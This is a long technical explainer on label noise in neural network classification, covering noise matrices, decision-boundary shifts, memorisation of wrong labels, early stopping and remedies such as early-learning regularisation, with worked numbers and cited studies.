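# Label noise in neural network training: why wrong labels do harm, and what label smoothing, loss correction and reweighting do about it

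## Label noise and how it shifts the decision boundary

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a model's training data. The inputs, such as photographs, sentences or medical scans, are unchanged. The problem arises mainly in classification, where a model assigns each input to one of K classes, such as ten kinds of animal. Each training example pairs an input x with a label. The clean label is the example's true class, and the noisy label is the one recorded in the data set, whether right or wrong.

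A neural network classifier computes a score for each of K classes. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the total, which gives K positive numbers that add up to 1. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes this output as an approximation to the probability of each class given the input. Those probabilities need not be 0 or 1. If 70% of pictures that look like a particular blurred one show cats and 30% show dogs, the class probabilities for that picture are 0.7 and 0.3, and no classifier can be right about such pictures more than 70% of the time.

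Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the training examples. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. For the blurred picture, a network that answers "cat" with probability q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. So with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any function, minimising cross-entropy drives the output towards the class probabilities of the training labels, including the effect of any noise in them.

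The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest probability. If there are only two classes, each has a probability of 0.5 there. Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a model is well calibrated at a confidence of 0.8 if it is right on 80% of the inputs where it has that confidence.

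Practitioners split their data into three parts. They train the network on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and measure final accuracy on the test set. Research on label noise normally assumes a noisy training set and a clean test set, because if 40% of the test labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would score only 60%. A clean validation set is a bigger assumption, since someone has to pay for it.

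### Where wrong labels come from

Having experts carefully label a million items costs too much, so dataset builders use cheaper methods. Patrini and colleagues mention paying non-experts through crowdsourcing sites and using an image search keyword as the label for every picture the search returns. Text found next to an image can also be used as its label. Experts make mistakes too, especially in medicine, where the right answer may be hard to see.

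*Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) describes several image data sets that researchers use as tests. ANIMAL-10N contains pictures found by searching for ten animals in five easily confused pairs, such as cat and lynx. Fifteen students labeled them after an hour's training, and about 8% of the labels are wrong. WebVision has some 2.5 million pictures from Google and Flickr searches, with an estimated 20% of labels wrong. Clothing1M, a million pictures from shopping sites, has the highest error rate of the group, at about 38.5%. Its labels came from an automatic rule that labeled a picture whenever the surrounding text contained exactly one of 14 garment names. Clothing1M also includes hand-checked labels, 47,570 for training, 14,313 for validation and 10,526 for testing. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives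 the same range, 8.0% to 38.5%, for real data sets in general.

### Types of noise and the noise matrix

To study label errors in a controlled way, researchers usually take a clean data set and corrupt its labels by a known rule. For K classes, the rule can be written as a K × K noise matrix T, where T(i, j) is the probability that an example of true class i is labeled j. Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities that a label stays correct.

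Under symmetric noise, every class has the same error rate and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes. With K classes and a noise rate of ε, each diagonal entry of the transition matrix T is 1 − ε and every other entry is ε/(K − 1). Under asymmetric noise, the error rate depends on both the true class and the recorded class. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which people are more likely to confuse with a cat than with a fish. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) describes a common way to simulate asymmetric noise in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Some trucks are relabeled as automobiles, some birds as airplanes, some deer as horses, some cats as dogs and some dogs as cats.

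In instance-dependent noise, the probability of an error depends on the input x as well as the true class, so a blurred cat is more likely to be labeled a dog than a sharp one. The transition matrix then becomes a function T(x), with different transition probabilities for each input. This is the most realistic of the noise models and the hardest to work with. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) uses instance-dependent noise in text data, where features of the text determine the chance that a label is flipped.

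Authors count the noise rate in two ways, both described in *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020). Some select a share of the examples and give each a label drawn from the other K − 1 classes, so every selected label becomes wrong. Others draw the new label from all K classes, so some of the selected examples get their correct label back. If a share p of the labels is redrawn this way, the share of wrong labels is only p(K − 1)/K, as *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) also notes. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) redraws 25%, 50% or 75% of the labels from all classes, which on a ten-class data set makes 22.5%, 45% or 67.5% of all labels wrong. The difference is larger with two classes, where redrawing half the labels makes only a quarter of all labels wrong. Strictly, the noise rate is the probability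 that a label changes to a different class, so redraw figures need converting before they can be compared with it.

At a noise rate of 100%, the two ways of counting noise describe different data. If every label in a ten-class set is drawn at random from all ten classes, the labels contain no information about the true classes. If every label is drawn from the nine wrong classes, each label still rules out one class. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits whose labels were all drawn from the wrong classes. Its test accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing, which is possible only because the network had learned something about the true digit and avoided predicting it.

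### From clean to noisy class probabilities

The effect of T on what a network learns follows from a short calculation. Take an input x and ask how likely it is to carry the recorded label j. The true class must be one of the K classes, so the probability is a sum over all of them:

P(noisy label j | x) = Σᵢ P(noisy label j and true class i | x)

Each term in the sum is the probability that the true class is i, times the probability that class i turns into label j. For symmetric and asymmetric noise, T(i, j) supplies the second factor whatever the input is:

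P(noisy label j | x) = Σᵢ T(i, j) · P(true class i | x)

The sum runs down column j of the matrix, whereas multiplying a matrix by a vector sums along the rows, so in vector form the noisy class probabilities equal the transpose of T times the clean ones. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) write the same equation with T(x) in place of T, a form that also covers instance-dependent noise.

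Two classes are enough to show the consequences. Call them 0 and 1, let p be the clean probability of class 1 for some input, let a be the rate at which class 1 becomes 0, and let b be the rate at which class 0 becomes 1. The formula gives

noisy probability of class 1 = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b

Suppose 30% of class 1 is recorded as class 0 and no labels flip the other way. This could happen in a medical archive if doctors miss some cases of a disease but never report one that isn't there. Then a = 0.3, b = 0, and the noisy probability of class 1 is 0.7p. A classifier that has learned these noisy probabilities predicts class 1 only where 0.7p exceeds 0.5, which puts the boundary at p = 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 instead of the correct 0.5.

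Suppose an example's correct label is positive with probability p. If 30% of the labels in each class are flipped, its noisy label is positive with probability 0.4p + 0.3. This equals 0.5 exactly when p does, so the decision boundary does not move.

| Clean probability of class 1 | Noisy probability, 30% of class 1 flips | Noisy probability, 30% of both classes flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
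| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved the general result in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. As long as a + b is below 1, the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best classifier for the clean ones only in its threshold on the clean probability, which is (0.5 − b)/(1 − a − b) instead of 0.5. If both rates are known, correcting the threshold is simple in principle. In the one-way example, a clean probability of 0.5 corresponds to a noisy probability of 0.35, so the classifier should predict class 1 when the noisy probability is above 0.35. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) presents a method that uses such a shifted threshold. The method estimates the rates from a small audited sample and the noisy probabilities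 from the large noisy one.

The amount of accuracy lost to the shift depends on how many inputs fall between the two thresholds. At p = 0.7, the best prediction is class 1, which is correct 70% of the time. The classifier with the shifted boundary predicts class 0 and is correct 30% of the time, and collecting more data of the same sort will not fix this. But both classifiers make the same prediction for an input with a clean probability of 0.95 or 0.2. Feng and colleagues therefore divide inputs into those where noise preserves the most probable class and those where noise changes it. They point out that most earlier theory assumed that each input has a single certain class. Under that assumption, the second set is empty whenever the correct label remains the most common one, so the theory does not account for the damage to ambiguous inputs.

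### When the most probable class survives

Symmetric noise is mild in this respect for any number of classes. Insert its matrix into the formula, and the noisy probability of class k becomes

(1 − Kε/(K − 1)) · P(true class k | x) + ε/(K − 1)

Uniform label noise multiplies every class's probability by the same factor and adds the same constant. The ranking of the classes therefore stays the same as long as the factor is positive, which requires a noise rate below (K − 1)/K for K classes. Oyen et al. (2022) call this limit the tipping point in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. It is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. At the tipping point all classes look equally probable, and beyond it the ranking reverses.

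Symmetric noise shrinks the gaps between class probabilities. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, it multiplies each gap by about 0.56. If an input's two most likely classes have clean probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, their noisy probabilities are about 0.43 and 0.16, so the lead shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.28. A network that reproduces the noisy probabilities still predicts the right class, but its confidence is 0.43 when it should be 0.7. Symmetric noise therefore harms calibration even where it leaves the decision boundary unchanged.

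*Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that label noise is guaranteed to leave the most probable class unchanged, whatever the clean probabilities, only if it is symmetric at each input and its rate there is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. The rate may vary between inputs. Uneven errors favour some wrong class, which can change the most probable class when an input is close to a tie. If the true class of every input is certain, each class only has to keep its correct label more often than it receives any particular wrong one. Simulations with symmetric noise matched the theory. Logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on two-class data kept its accuracy until the noise rate reached 0.5, and a small network on ten classes of handwritten digits kept its accuracy until 0.9, after which accuracy fell abruptly in both.

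Oyen and colleagues put the tipping point for asymmetric noise as low as 50%, however many classes there are, because the errors may all go to one rival class. For ambiguous inputs, lower rates can change the most probable label. The CIFAR-10 recipe relabels some trucks as automobiles but not the reverse. At a rate of 40%, a picture that could be either therefore needs a clean truck probability above 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, before "truck" becomes its most probable noisy label. In the same benchmark at the same rate, the threshold between cat and dog stays at 0.5 because those labels are swapped in both directions.

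Errors that depend on the input can do harm at still lower rates, because they can be concentrated in part of the data. An overall rate of 10% may mean that 60% of the labels are wrong in one sixth of the data and none elsewhere. Oyen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with up to ten classes, 100 training examples per class and a network with two hidden layers. They flipped labels mostly on inputs far from the true boundaries, each time to the most plausible wrong class, which creates a new boundary where there was none. Accuracy on clean test labels fell significantly at noise rates of 10% and 20%. They designed this noise to be close to a worst case, and human annotators presumably err more on borderline inputs than on obvious ones. Still, symmetric noise is an easy test of a method's robustness, even at a rate of 50%.

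### Why the guarantee needs a flexible model and unlimited data

So far we have assumed that the classifier learns the noisy class probabilities exactly. In practice it doesn't, either because the training set is finite or because the model is too simple to represent those probabilities.

When label noise shrinks the gap, learning requires more data. Zhu and colleagues measure the shrinkage by the ratio of the noisy gap to the clean gap, which is 1 − Kε/(K − 1) for symmetric noise. In their lower bound on the worst-case error of any learning method, one term is inversely proportional to this ratio and to the square root of the number of examples. With two classes and 40% of the labels in each class flipped, the ratio is 0.2, so returning that term to its clean-label value takes 25 times as many examples.

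Simple models have a worse problem, which extra data does not cure. The standard result is in Long and Servedio's *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (2009), which studies boosting, a family of algorithms that combine basic classifiers through a weighted vote. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the vote gives each input a score, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. Many boosting algorithms choose the weights by minimising a convex loss on the score times the label. This loss is a smooth curve that never rises as the product grows and flattens out towards zero. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is of this type. Long and Servedio's later note, *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), lists which common losses the theorem covers. The theorem does not cover the hinge loss, used in support vector machines, because its curve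 has a corner.

The theorem holds that for any such loss, and any symmetric noise rate above zero and below one half, there is a small data set which a weighted vote can classify perfectly, but on which minimising the loss under noise gets half the examples wrong. The data set has two features and four examples, all of true class +1:

- one at (1, 0), which the authors call the "large margin" example
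- one at (γ, 5γ), the "puller", where γ is a small positive number
- two identical ones at (γ, −γ), the "penalizers"

The first feature is positive in all four examples, so a vote that relies on it alone makes no mistakes. A large weight on this feature would give the three examples near the origin confident positive scores. But it would give the example at (1, 0) a much larger score, and if each label flips with a small probability, the flipped copies of that example would incur a very large loss. The algorithm gets a lower total loss by keeping the first weight moderate and raising the second, which gives the puller a good score because its second feature is 5γ. The higher second weight also pushes the penalizers' scores below zero.

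With the logistic loss, a noise rate of 10% and γ = 0.05, the loss is smallest at weights of about 2.92 and 3.54. The example at (1, 0) then scores 2.92, the puller 1.03 and both penalizers −0.03, so the model misclassifies two of the four examples. A model free to give each point its own score would give all of them 2.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9, and would classify every one correctly. Long and Servedio explain that a flexible model can make the loss on every error equally small by being equally uncertain everywhere, while a linear model has to trade many errors with a small loss against a few with a large loss.

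Neither stopping training early nor limiting the size of the weights beforehand prevents the algorithm from failing. Three boosting algorithms were also tested on 100 larger artificial data sets of similar design, each with 4,000 examples, 21 features and 10% noise. A plain majority vote of the features classifies all the clean examples correctly, but the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

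The theorem shows that a bad data set exists for each loss and noise rate, but not how common such data sets are. The logistic regression that Zhu and colleagues tested belongs to the same class of simple models with convex losses, and it performed well on ordinary data with heavy symmetric noise. The cause of the failure is also disputed. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute it to the linear model rather than to convex losses or boosting algorithms as such. Their argument is limited good news for neural networks, which are nonlinear.

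### Two separate harms

A large network can memorise the recorded label of each example, right or wrong, without learning any pattern that carries over to new examples. This can happen regardless of where the boundary of the noisy class probabilities lies. Patrini and colleagues observe that, in theory, a high-capacity model with enough samples should withstand almost any level of symmetric noise, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that large networks trained directly on noisy labels often overfit in practice.

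Feng and colleagues separate the two harms by comparing two end points of training. At the first, the network has learned the noisy class probabilities perfectly, as it would from unlimited data. The only harm is then a shifted target, which causes miscalibrated confidence and wrong answers on inputs where noise has changed the most probable class. At the second, the network has minimized its loss on a finite training set, which they model as containing every input once, with a single noisy label. Cross-entropy is then smallest when the network puts all its probability on that label, so the network repeats each error with full confidence. In a ten-class problem with unambiguous pictures and 40% symmetric noise, the noise does not change the most probable class, so a network at the first end point would classify every picture correctly, while one at the second would get 40% of them wrong.

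## How neural networks memorise wrong labels

A network trained on noisy labels usually learns to predict the true classes first, even for many of the mislabelled examples, and memorises the wrong labels later. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss explains both this order and the eventual memorisation.

### How hard each label pulls

Networks learn by gradient descent. The algorithm takes a small batch of examples, computes how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the training set is an epoch.

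The loss depends on the weights through the K class scores. If z_k is the score of class k and y is the recorded class, cross-entropy equals log Σ exp(z_k) − z_y. Its derivative with respect to each score is

- p_y − 1 for the recorded class
- p_k for every other class

where p_k is the probability the network gives to class k. A training step therefore raises the recorded class's score in proportion to 1 − p_y, and lowers every other score in proportion to that class's probability. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, point out that the label enters the gradient only through this difference between prediction and label. The rest of the gradient describes how the scores depend on the weights, and it is the same whatever the label.

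In a ten-class data set with 20% symmetric noise, about 800 of every 1,000 cat pictures carry the label "cat" and about 22 carry each of the nine wrong labels. An untrained network gives every class a probability near 0.1, so each picture pushes the score of its labelled class up by about 0.9 and every other score down by about 0.1. Over the 1,000 pictures, the cat score receives 800 × 0.9 upwards and 200 × 0.1 downwards, a net push of about 700, while each wrong class receives a net push of about −78. The network's prediction for a cat labelled "ship" therefore also moves towards "cat", because the picture shares most of its features with the other cats.

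The balance changes as the network improves. In the table, the pull of a label is 1 minus the probability the network gives to the recorded class. The values are calculated assuming that the network gives the same probability to the true class of every picture and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes.

| Probability of the true class | Pull of one correct label | Pull of one wrong label | Total of 800 correct labels | Total of 200 wrong labels |
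|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 720 | 180 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 400 | 189 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 160 | 196 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 8 | 200 |

By the last row, the wrong fifth of the data pulls 25 times as hard as the correct four fifths.

A strong pull leads to memorisation only if the network can change the scores of one picture while hardly changing those of similar ones. If it could only move the cat score of all 1,000 pictures together, training would settle at a probability of 0.8, where 800 upward pushes of 0.2 cancel 200 downward pushes of 0.8. That is the noisy class probability, and the prediction is still "cat". A large network can adjust pictures separately, so it can become almost certain about the correctly labelled cats and then fit the mislabelled ones one at a time. The last row of the table is a limiting case, since a real network has usually begun to fit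 some of the errors before it is that confident everywhere.

Correct labels have a smaller early advantage under asymmetric noise than under symmetric noise. If all 200 wrong labels are "dog", the dog score receives a net push of +100 at the first step, compared with −78 under symmetric noise. The network then learns the common error as a pattern, alongside the true classes.

### Random labels and the order of learning

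Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much a network can memorise when the labels have no pattern to learn. They gave each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 a class drawn at random from all ten, which makes 90% of the labels wrong, and kept the training settings the same. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing, compared with 85.75% when it was trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor.

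The usual safeguards did not reliably stop networks from memorising random labels. Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random units during training. With both, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of its random labels, although a small AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input features. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line, where they land at n different points, and puts the threshold of one unit just before each point. Each successive unit along the line then sets the output for one more example without changing the earlier outputs.

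*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that deep networks are not a simple class of models, even allowing for how they are trained, yet they generalise well on natural data. Their capacity therefore cannot explain which labels they memorise, or when.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a small network for a single epoch from 100 random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With true labels, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random labels, the error rate varied much less between examples, which suggests that the network was fitting each one more or less independently.

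In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples in MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the networks fitted the noise. They also searched for a tiny change to each validation picture, at most 0.3 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, that would alter the predicted class. The share of pictures with such a change rose sharply while the network was fitting noise. Memorising wrong labels had therefore moved decision boundaries close to many ordinary inputs, which helps explain why memorisation reduces accuracy on new inputs.

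Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random, and tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled examples separately. In the early epochs the network predicted the true class for many of the wrongly labelled pictures, but later it predicted their wrong labels.

They then proved that the same sequence occurs in a simpler model, a linear classifier separating two clouds of points centred at +v and −v. The proof requires a small spread along each dimension and a ratio of dimensions to examples between 1 minus the noise rate and 1. At first all examples have similar residuals (the differences between prediction and label), and most labels are right, so the gradient points roughly along v. Once the classifier lines up with v, the residuals of the correct examples shrink and those of the wrong ones grow. The gradient then turns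 towards directions at right angles to v, and with enough dimensions, there are enough of these to fit every wrong label. Early learning is therefore not unique to deep networks. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes a related result for deep linear networks trained on squared error, which learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and so fit the noise late.

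### The rise and fall of test accuracy

Clean test accuracy therefore rises during the first epochs, peaks, and then declines as the network fits the wrong labels. How far it declines depends on the noise rate. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of CIFAR-10 training labels replaced at random, their networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every level, but the final test error rose steadily with that share towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

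Baygorrea and Gomes checked that what a network stores in the second phase is useless beyond the training set. They trained a network of about 670,000 weights on MNIST for 200 epochs and measured how much its predictions revealed about the noisy label once the true class was known. On the training set, this rose with the share of wrong labels the network reproduced. On held-out digits with freshly drawn noisy labels, it stayed near zero.

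Even so, networks do not always memorise every label. With Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, none of their runs on noisy data fitted 99.9% of the labels within the 200 epochs.

### Where the memory of wrong labels sits

*The Malignant Tail*, a paper of March 2026, claimed that a network stores memorised random label noise apart from the patterns it has learned, so the noise can be removed after training. The features a network computes for each input form a vector with many dimensions, and principal component analysis ranks the directions in that space by how much the features vary along them. According to the paper, gradient descent gathers the true classes into a few high-variance directions and pushes random label noise into the many low-variance ones, so removing the low-variance directions after training recovers the network's best accuracy. The claim did not extend to systematic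 errors.

*Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), the September revision of the same paper, narrows the earlier claim to linear classifiers trained on the frozen features of an existing network. Wang and Zhang used three networks pretrained on ImageNet and added label noise to CIFAR-10. At 40% noise, keeping only an intermediate number of the strongest feature directions raised clean accuracy by up to 36 points over the default classifier. Keeping the same number of random directions helped less. A classifier with access to all directions did better still once its settings were tuned, so Wang and Zhang offer the procedure as a diagnostic rather than a competitive remedy. Their experiments don't show whether a network that learned its own features under label noise would separate signal from error in the same way.

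*Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) gives further evidence that learning and memorisation are partly separable. It compares two small networks on MNIST, one trained on real labels and one on shuffled labels, both with more than 99% training accuracy. After training on real labels, 6.4% of the spectrum of the first layer's weights lay outside the range expected of random weights, compared with 76% after training on shuffled labels. Memorising the shuffled labels had spread the weight changes over many directions, while training on real labels had concentrated them in a few. The study compares pure learning with pure memorisation, which is easier than separating the two within one network.

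*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) tests ways to separate the learned rule from the memorised errors in networks trained on modular arithmetic with some wrong answers. Keeping only the dominant frequencies in the trained network improved test accuracy. Replacing the activation function after training with one of a different shape often improved it too, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell. However, filtering by frequency relies on knowing that the solution to modular arithmetic is periodic, and for most tasks the form of the solution is not known in advance.

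Research on language models offers a more general method, though it deals more with memorised text than with wrong labels. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted the components of a model's weights by how sharply the loss curves along them, since the loss curves more sharply around memorised examples. Editing the weights on this basis suppressed recitation of memorised text, but it also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts. Some useful abilities apparently depend on the same specialised directions in the weights as memorised examples do.

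Researchers have also looked for memorisation at particular depths in the network. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) describes work by Baldock and colleagues, who found that predictions for mislabelled examples settle in the last few layers. The paper proposes a form of dropout that steers memorisation into chosen neurons during training, so that nobody would have to find the errors afterwards.

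### A trace in the gradients

Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, looked for memorisation in the gradients rather than the finished weights. For each training example, they computed the gradient of the last layer, which is the residual multiplied by the features entering that layer. They then subtracted the average gradient and measured how many directions the remaining variation spread over. They used the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised spectrum. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 50 if it spreads evenly over 50. "Fisher" in the title refers to the Fisher information matrix, a closely related object.

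The effective rank rose as networks began to fit wrong labels and fell after they had fitted them. This agrees with the account of the residuals above. Wrongly labelled examples keep large residuals that point to many different classes, so they add variation in directions that correctly labelled examples barely use. On CIFAR-10, the effective rank for ResNet18, an 18-layer network, peaked at about 29 with clean labels, 63 at a symmetric noise rate of 20%, and 97 at 60%.

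To find the examples responsible, Bathula and Joshi removed them one at a time and recomputed the rank. They did this with three types of network, each trained on 20,000 pictures with half the labels wrong. Among the 100 examples that contributed most, the share with wrong labels was:

| Network and data | Wrong labels among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% |
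| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 69.2% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 92.2% |

Difficulty alone did not explain the result, because correctly labelled pictures with a high loss made a slightly negative contribution on average, while wrongly labelled pictures that the network had already memorised made a large positive one. The pattern also held for human mistakes. On CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by people, wrong labels made up 39.7% of the examples tested and 94.4% of the top 100.

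The measure is much weaker over the data as a whole. It ranks a random wrongly labelled example above a random correctly labelled one between 60% and 81% of the time, depending on the network and data, compared with 50% by chance. In some settings the plain loss does better. The measure also can't yet be used to decide when to stop training. The rise in rank often began before test accuracy fell, by 29 epochs on average for the human labels, but the authors took its start as the point where 20% of the eventual rise was complete, which can't be known until training ends. The lead time was also less stable in the vision transformer, and larger models haven't been tested.

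### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping ends training near the peak of clean accuracy. If a clean validation set is available, you can find that peak by measuring accuracy on it after every epoch and keeping the best weights. Without one, the training loss is a poor guide, because it keeps falling while the network memorises the wrong labels.

A noisy validation set can replace a clean one if the errors are symmetric. Such errors shrink differences in accuracy by the same factor as the gaps between class probabilities, so accuracy on the noisy labels peaks at the same epoch as clean accuracy, as long as the noise rate is below the tipping point. With ten classes and 40% noise, a nine-point fall in clean accuracy appears as a five-point fall, so the validation set has to be larger to detect it. If the errors are asymmetric, the two accuracies may peak at different epochs, because the network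 can raise its accuracy on the noisy labels by repeating a common error.

Baygorrea and Gomes tested a stopping rule that needs no labels. It stops training at the epoch where the average "statistical complexity" of the network's predictions is highest. This score multiplies a prediction's entropy by its distance from an even spread, so it is zero when the network is completely undecided or certain. Over 40 MNIST runs with noise rates from 20% to 80%, the rule lost 16.3 points less test accuracy than the better of two naive choices: training to the end, or stopping when the training loss levelled off. It roughly matched established stopping rules up to 40% noise but did much worse from 60%. It also did worse than they did when all the mislabelled examples in a class had the same wrong label, where the score peaked within the first two epochs.

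Stopping training before a network memorises wrong labels may also prevent it from learning rare but correct examples. Natural data contain many rare cases whose features occur only once in the training set. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* notes, citing earlier work, that a network has to memorise these cases to predict them correctly. The possible gain from stopping early varies by data set, even with the original labels. In one ImageNet run by Zhang and colleagues, test accuracy peaked at 72.57% and ended at 67.18%, but on CIFAR-10 they saw no potential benefit from stopping early.

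An alternative is to limit what the network can store and then train it to the end. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) tests a penalty that pushes weight matrices towards fewer independent directions, assuming that no clean validation set exists. On MNIST, its advantage over ordinary weight decay grew with the noise, reaching 17.78 points at 60% noise, and the network memorised fewer wrong labels. With the language model BERT, the gain over a comparable penalty was at most 4.59 points.

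### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues use the early phase without ending training there. Their method, early-learning regularisation, keeps a target t for each example, a set of class probabilities computed from the network's own past outputs. The loss for one example becomes

cross-entropy + λ · log(1 − Σ_k p_k t_k)

where λ sets the strength of the second term. The sum is large when the current prediction p agrees with the target, so lowering the loss means staying close to what the network predicted earlier.

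The effect shows in the gradient. The new term adds λg_c to the residual of each class c, where

g_c = p_c / (1 − Σ_k p_k t_k) · Σ_k (t_k − t_c) p_k

If there are two classes and both the prediction and the target give the true class a probability of 0.9, then Σ_k p_k t_k is 0.82, and g for the true class is 0.9/0.18 × (0.1 − 0.9) × 0.1 = −0.4. With λ = 2.25, the term adds −0.9 to the residual of the true class.

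If the label is wrong, cross-entropy alone gives the true class a residual of +0.9, which would push its score down. The new term, g, cancels this exactly, so the example no longer lowers that score. If the label is correct, g changes the residual from −0.1 to −1.0, so the example keeps pushing the score up strongly after its cross-entropy gradient has nearly vanished. Because of the logarithm, g is still −0.49 when prediction and target are both 0.99, whereas the ordinary residual of a correct label has shrunk to −0.01. Penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between prediction and target, a more obvious choice, led the network to overfit the targets instead.

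In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 40% noise, the method prevented the memorisation seen with ordinary cross-entropy, and the network kept improving on correctly labelled examples. On standard benchmarks and real data, it performed comparably to the best methods of the time. The method still depends on good early predictions, because if the network learns a common error in the first epochs, the target contains that error and the extra term preserves it. Small-loss selection, which trains mainly on the examples the network fits best, relies on the same early phase. Liu and colleagues object that these easy examples have small gradients, which slows learning.

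### Why plentiful data can make random noise harmless

Networks sometimes do well even when almost all their training labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures and added increasing numbers of examples with labels drawn at random from all classes. They trained networks with no remedy for label noise and tested them on clean data.

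| Data set | Random labels per clean label | Share of all labels that are wrong | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | over 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

The first row is just below the 90% tipping point for ten classes. Architecture mattered, since a simple perceptron scored only about 40% at that level.

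These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict, because the two experiments changed different things. Zhang and colleagues kept the data set the same size, so every wrong label replaced a correct one. Rolnick and colleagues left all the correct labels in place and found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones. The number of correct labels needed grew slightly faster than the ratio of noisy to correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 with fifty for each, or 510,000 examples in all.

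Their design also made memorisation difficult. Most of the noisy examples were repeats of the same pictures with conflicting labels, so the network could not fit them all. The loss is lowest when the network predicts the proportions of labels given to each picture, and the true class is still slightly more common than any other. Repetition cannot be the full explanation, because a control on MNIST with 2,500 clean labels gave essentially the same results when the noisy labels belonged to new pictures. With enough similar pictures, the network may fit their common pattern much as it fits identical pictures. The gradients from random errors point in many directions and largely cancel within a batch, which leaves a small but consistent gradient towards the true class.

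More data also delay memorisation. Arpit and colleagues found that the time a network needs to fit its whole training set grows with the number of examples, and grows faster when some of the inputs are random noise. Once the training set is large enough, the network no longer has the capacity to store every example. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under symmetric noise at any rate below the tipping point, networks reach the best possible accuracy if their outputs converge to the class probabilities as the data grow. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so its guarantee does not cover a network that goes through a limited data set hundreds of times.

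It also does not cover uneven errors. Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with twenty noisy labels for every clean one, and biased the errors towards particular classes. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. For this more general kind of noise, Priebe and colleagues conjecture that methods that use the noisy data will outperform those that ignore it.

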